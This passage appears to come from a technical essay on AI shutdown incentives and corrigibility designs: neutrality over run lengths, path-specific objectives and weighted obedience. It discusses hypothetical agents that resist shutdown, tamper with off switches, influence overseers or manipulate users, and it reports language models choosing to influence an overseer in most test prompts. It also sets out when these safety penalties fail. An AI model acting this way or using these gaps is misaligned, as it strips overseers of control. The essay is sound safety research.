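| | Runs for one step | Runs for two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
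| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Its leverage over the second step is 0.8, the stakes are 2 and the cost is 1, so its net incentive is $0.8 \times 2 - 1 = 0.6$. A neutral agent compares only runs of the same length. Whether it runs for one step or two, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting (1 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 2), so it allows shutdown. If the second step produced two million paperclips, leverage of less than one in a million would be enough to make the maximizer resist, but the neutral agent would still allow shutdown.

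Deriving this behaviour from an absence of preference also requires assuming that the agent won't spend resources to shift probability between options it has no preference between. If a shop gives away ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to make competent agents behave this way, because spending resources on such a shift is wasteful. For example, an agent sent to fetch coffee should not bribe the barista to hand over one of two identical cups.

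Thornley argues that a competent agent never completely rules out a run length, whether it allows or resists shutdown. Allowing and resisting are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths, and the agent can prefer one to the other. So an agent that chooses at random between run lengths need not resist shutdown at random.

### When resisting costs nothing

Thornley's guarantee requires that, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every run length and better for at least one. Thornley expects this to hold in almost all situations, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

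Weak channels are probably the most likely exceptions, since some take no effort to use. In the earlier example of two equally good wordings of a summary, an ordinary maximizer always picks the one that favours its survival. A neutral agent has no preference and chooses at random, so it sometimes uses the channel, but not systematically.

An agent can also block its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. As in Carey's case of a slight benefit, the action that blocks shutdown is also the best way to pursue the goal. Thornley replies that the agent would leave the button alone if it were somewhere else, so developers need only provide several ways to shut the agent down. If the agent had a 10 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent methods, the chance of it blocking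 all five would be 1 in 100,000.

A more difficult exception arises if the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown and survives concludes it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting still yields fewer paperclips than allowing shutdown if the agent runs for one step (0 against 1), but more if it runs for two (10 against 3), so Neutrality alone doesn't determine which it chooses. Under Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible run length without weighting them by how probable each length is. If a paperclip counts equally in short and long runs, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 10, so the agent resists.

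Thornley expects this to cause few problems in practice. Surviving without having resisted is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Surviving after only a little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after serious resistance. In Thornley's example, an agent that resists with very few resources expects 11 paperclips in the second step, but resisting raises its chance of reaching that step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. The agent prefers this to more serious resistance, so its leverage over its own shutdown falls from 0.8 to 0.0001. The evidence also matters less as the agent becomes surer of how powerful it is.

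Developers can also train the agent to dislike resisting. The aversion has to outweigh leverage times stakes to deter an ordinary maximizer, but even a very weak aversion would be enough to deter a neutral agent when resisting has no other advantage.

### Training neutral agents

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to choose at random between run lengths. Their reward function reduces the reward for choosing the same length again and again. In round $i$ of a series, an agent that collects coins worth $c$ receives

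$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ is the number of times it has already chosen that run length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that has chosen the short run twice has its next reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the short run again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses the long one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as it can.

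The researchers used this method on PPO and A2C reinforcement learning agents in small grids, each with a button to delay shutdown. They also used it to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task with five possible answers. In the results below, usefulness is the share of available coins an agent collected for the run length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chose the same length and 1 if it chose two lengths equally often. All scores come from grids or prompts held out of training.

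| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, neutral training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The two grid agents became more useful on unfamiliar grids, perhaps because random choice kept them from memorizing the training grids.

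Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 prompts that offered a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative brought a higher reward for any given run length. Models with ordinary training chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for models trained to be neutral.

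This is a large reduction, but the choice has the same structure as Thornley's paperclip example, and a fully neutral agent would never influence the overseer. A model that chose at random would influence the overseer about half the time. The training may therefore have taught the model to choose at random without teaching it to avoid giving something up for a longer run. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work.

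### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying is better whether or not it leads to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates this objection with a similar case, in which a shady character asks for \$10 to protect a parked car. The owner would rather not have paid whether or not the windscreen is smashed, but paying makes it much less likely to be smashed. The owner should pay because an intact windscreen is worth more than \$10. A neutral agent has no such preference for running longer, so by its own preferences it isn't making a mistake.

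That reply does not address Thorstad's other complaint, that neutral agents perform worse. In one training world, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 4, whereas a neutral agent chooses each half the time and gets 3 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501. The neutral agent's usefulness score is perfect in both cases because it is compared only with agents that chose the same run length.

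In the paperclip example, the neutral agent makes 0.6 fewer paperclips on average, which equals the maximizer's net incentive to resist. In general, when an agent gives up a longer run rather than use resources to get it, the performance it loses equals the incentive that neutrality removes. The loss is therefore small when the agent has little leverage and the stakes are modest, and large when the agent could do much more by running longer. Giving up the longer run is desirable if the operators want to stop the agent. But a neutral agent also has no reason to spend effort asking for another hour to finish work its operators want, unless they reward the request separately.

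### Removing a path from the objective

Designers can also exclude a channel from an agent's objective while leaving the rest of the objective unchanged. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate variables, such as a person's political views, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to specify a good reward. The agent rates each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable took the value it would have had under a default action. With $a_0$ as the default and $a_1$ as the action under consideration, its advantage is

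$$E(U_{a_1,\,X_{a_0}}) - E(U_{a_0}) = -C.$$

The path-specific objective removes $LS$ from the net incentive and keeps only the effect that does not pass through the delicate variable. If using the channel otherwise lowers the agent's utility, that remaining effect is negative and the agent chooses the default. If the effect is positive, the agent chooses the new action, whatever happens to the delicate variable.

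In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long way and gets 1. If the person is in the river for some other reason, perhaps because the agent made a random mistake, the agent takes the short way.

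This is different from asking the agent to keep the variable unchanged. The agent may still affect it as a side effect, so the design is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right places but stays shut if they use it as a hammer.

The method was tested in the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues used, where users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. All three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But the drift did not stop, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations repeatedly show users what they already like, so they strengthen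 users' preferences even if the system has no incentive to strengthen them.

The agent also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone cannot generally provide this once an effect extends beyond a single time step, so designers must rely on simulation or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, predicting how the variable usually changes, or holding it at its current value.

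### Correlated variables and the problem of proxies

Stuart Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that an agent can get around such a design without breaking any of its rules. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them equipment. A player who loses to someone with an expensive, flashy sword may overrate it and buy one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. If the system calculates expected sales using the player's original opinion of the items instead of the new one, it expects the player to buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy one.

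If a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword, a player who faces it not only overrates it but also starts to learn how to use one. The system never sees a player who has learned about maces but kept the original opinion of them, so its data cannot show which of the two changes leads to sales. The design works if the system attributes sales to opinion. But if it attributes them to knowledge, the stakes move to a correlated variable that the designers did not exclude, so resetting the opinion makes no difference and the system promotes the mace as before.

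In the comments on the post, the researchers who developed the causal method agree that a variable with no control incentive may still be at risk from side effects. Those defending the post reply that this is more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Holtman also replies there, and argues that the method suppresses the incentive without removing all influence. His example is a site that recommends five posts in a row and loses the reader as soon as they stop clicking. Readers click on each post about cats with a probability of 50 per cent. They click on a first post about pandas with a probability of 40 per cent, but after reading it they like pandas enough to click on all the rest. The expected number of clicks is

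$$\begin{aligned} \text{Cats:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97 \\ \text{Pandas:}\quad & 5 \times 0.4 = 2.00 \\ \text{Pandas, with opinions held fixed:}\quad & 0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66. \end{aligned}$$

An ordinary system recommends pandas, while one designed to ignore changes in readers' opinions recommends cats. The design therefore works here, but it would not help if every available post changed those opinions.

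For the mace example, Holtman suggests also resetting the player's knowledge to its original value. Designers could do the same for every correlated variable they identify, but each added reset makes the system less able to increase sales. Holtman notes that if designers reset enough variables, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

### Giving obedience strict priority

A priority ordering leaves a task's value unchanged but never lets it outweigh obedience. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with an agent that receives a bonus for following its operator's instruction to shut down or keep running. The bonus guarantees obedience only if it exceeds the greatest possible difference in task utility, added up across all the agent's tasks. If the difference is up to 1 per task, a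 bonus of 10 is enough for nine tasks but not for eleven.

An infinite bonus for obeying would outweigh any number of tasks, but it would leave the agent no reason to prefer good work to bad, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2. Benavoli and colleagues recommend a lexicographic utility instead. The agent compares options first by obedience and considers the task only when options tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Such a utility is non-Archimedean, meaning here that no number of completed tasks can add up to the value of obeying.

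Under strict priority, an agent puts the probability of obedience first, so even a one in a trillion improvement in that probability outweighs any amount of useful work. The threshold leverage for anything that serves the top priority is therefore zero, so even very weak channels matter, and the agent might check its shutdown button repeatedly without starting its task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a strict rule against killing, which could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot.

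A rule that covers only an agent's response to an instruction avoids endless checking, but it doesn't stop the agent from influencing whether the instruction is given. An agent that will certainly obey gets the same top-level utility whether or not its operator tells it to shut down. Its task utility then decides which outcome it prefers, so if it can do more of its task while running, it has a reason to make the instruction less likely.

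### How large a finite weight must be

A large finite penalty can do the same job as strict priority as long as the stakes have a known limit. Suppose an agent loses $w$ units of utility for any attempt to interfere with shutdown, and its task utility always lies between $-B$ and $B$. The stakes are then at most $2B$, and an attempt with leverage $L$ gains it at most $2BL$. The penalty is certain to outweigh this if

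$$w > 2BL.$$

The penalty for trying to prevent shutdown has to exceed $2B$ if the agent has complete control over shutdown, but only $0.002B$ if its leverage $L$ is 0.001. If the agent instead loses $w$ only when the attempt succeeds, the expected penalty is $wL$. Leverage then cancels out, so $w$ has to exceed $2B$ however slight the agent's influence.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to rank five objectives: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Call their weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, from largest to smallest. Acting without waiting for permission changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which reduces the agent's utility by $2\alpha_1$. At most, the agent can gain $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on irreversible effects and $2B\alpha_5$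 on the task. Deference therefore wins if

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Similar reasoning gives $\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$ for truthfulness and $\alpha_4 > 2B\alpha_5/c$ for irreversible effects. For the argument to work, $c$ must be the smallest impact penalty that any violation brings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all these conditions. An agent that acts without permission loses 68 units on deference and can gain at most 2 on its task. Suppose it finds an opportunity worth 100 and expects the person to refuse permission, which would leave it with 0. If its other scores don't change, it gains a net 32 by going ahead without permission. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a limit on the stakes that this opportunity exceeds.

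The design fails at even lower stakes when the agent has slight influence over the off switch. Nayebi's second objective penalizes an action by how much it changes the expected probability that the switch works, so the penalty is proportional to leverage. With the weights above, the penalty for reducing that probability by 0.001 is 0.023. Even if the fourth objective penalizes the same change in full, the total penalty is only 0.044. That is enough to deter tampering when the stakes are 2, because the influence is then worth only 0.002. When the stakes are 100, the influence is worth 0.1, and the agent tampers with the switch if it loses nothing else by doing so.

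A change of 0.001 is also smaller than the $c$ of 0.1 in this example. To cover it, $c$ would have to be 0.001, and the fourth weight would have to exceed 2,000. Since the weights are in descending order, the first would then have to exceed 3,000. With this method, designers need larger weights to rule out weaker influence.

Small margins also make the design less tolerant of error. Nayebi proves that if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly or plans badly, the probability of a violation is at most the combined error times the sum of $1/\Delta$ over the three margins $\Delta$ by which safety outweighs the competing terms. In the example, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 11 per cent.

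### Finite weights and patient agents

An agent that plans ahead may accept a penalty now for the sake of later rewards, and these include rewards for safe behaviour. Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many steps therefore requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The three margins are

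$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \qquad \Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5, \qquad \Delta_3 = c\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5.$$

No choice of weights can meet this requirement unless the agent is extremely impatient. Let $D$ be the smallest of the three margins. Since $c$ is at most 1, the third margin implies that $\alpha_4$ is larger than $D$. The weights are in descending order, so $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_2$ are larger than $D$ too. The first margin then implies that $\alpha_1$ is larger than $2D$. The weights in the bracket therefore add up to more than $5D$, and the requirement implies

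$$D > \frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma < \frac{1}{11}.$$

The guarantee therefore applies only to agents that value a reward one step away at less than about 9 per cent of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests that future designs could widen the gaps between weights as the discount factor approaches 1. But larger safety weights also increase the later rewards that could tempt the agent, so they cannot satisfy this condition. The theorem does not guarantee that a patient agent with Nayebi's weights will behave safely, though it might, since the condition is sufficient for safety and may not be necessary.

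Strict priority does not solve this if the agent ranks its options by total obedience over time, because it would disobey once if that let it keep running and obey many later instructions. The priority has to apply separately to each decision, so that later obedience cannot make up for disobedience now.
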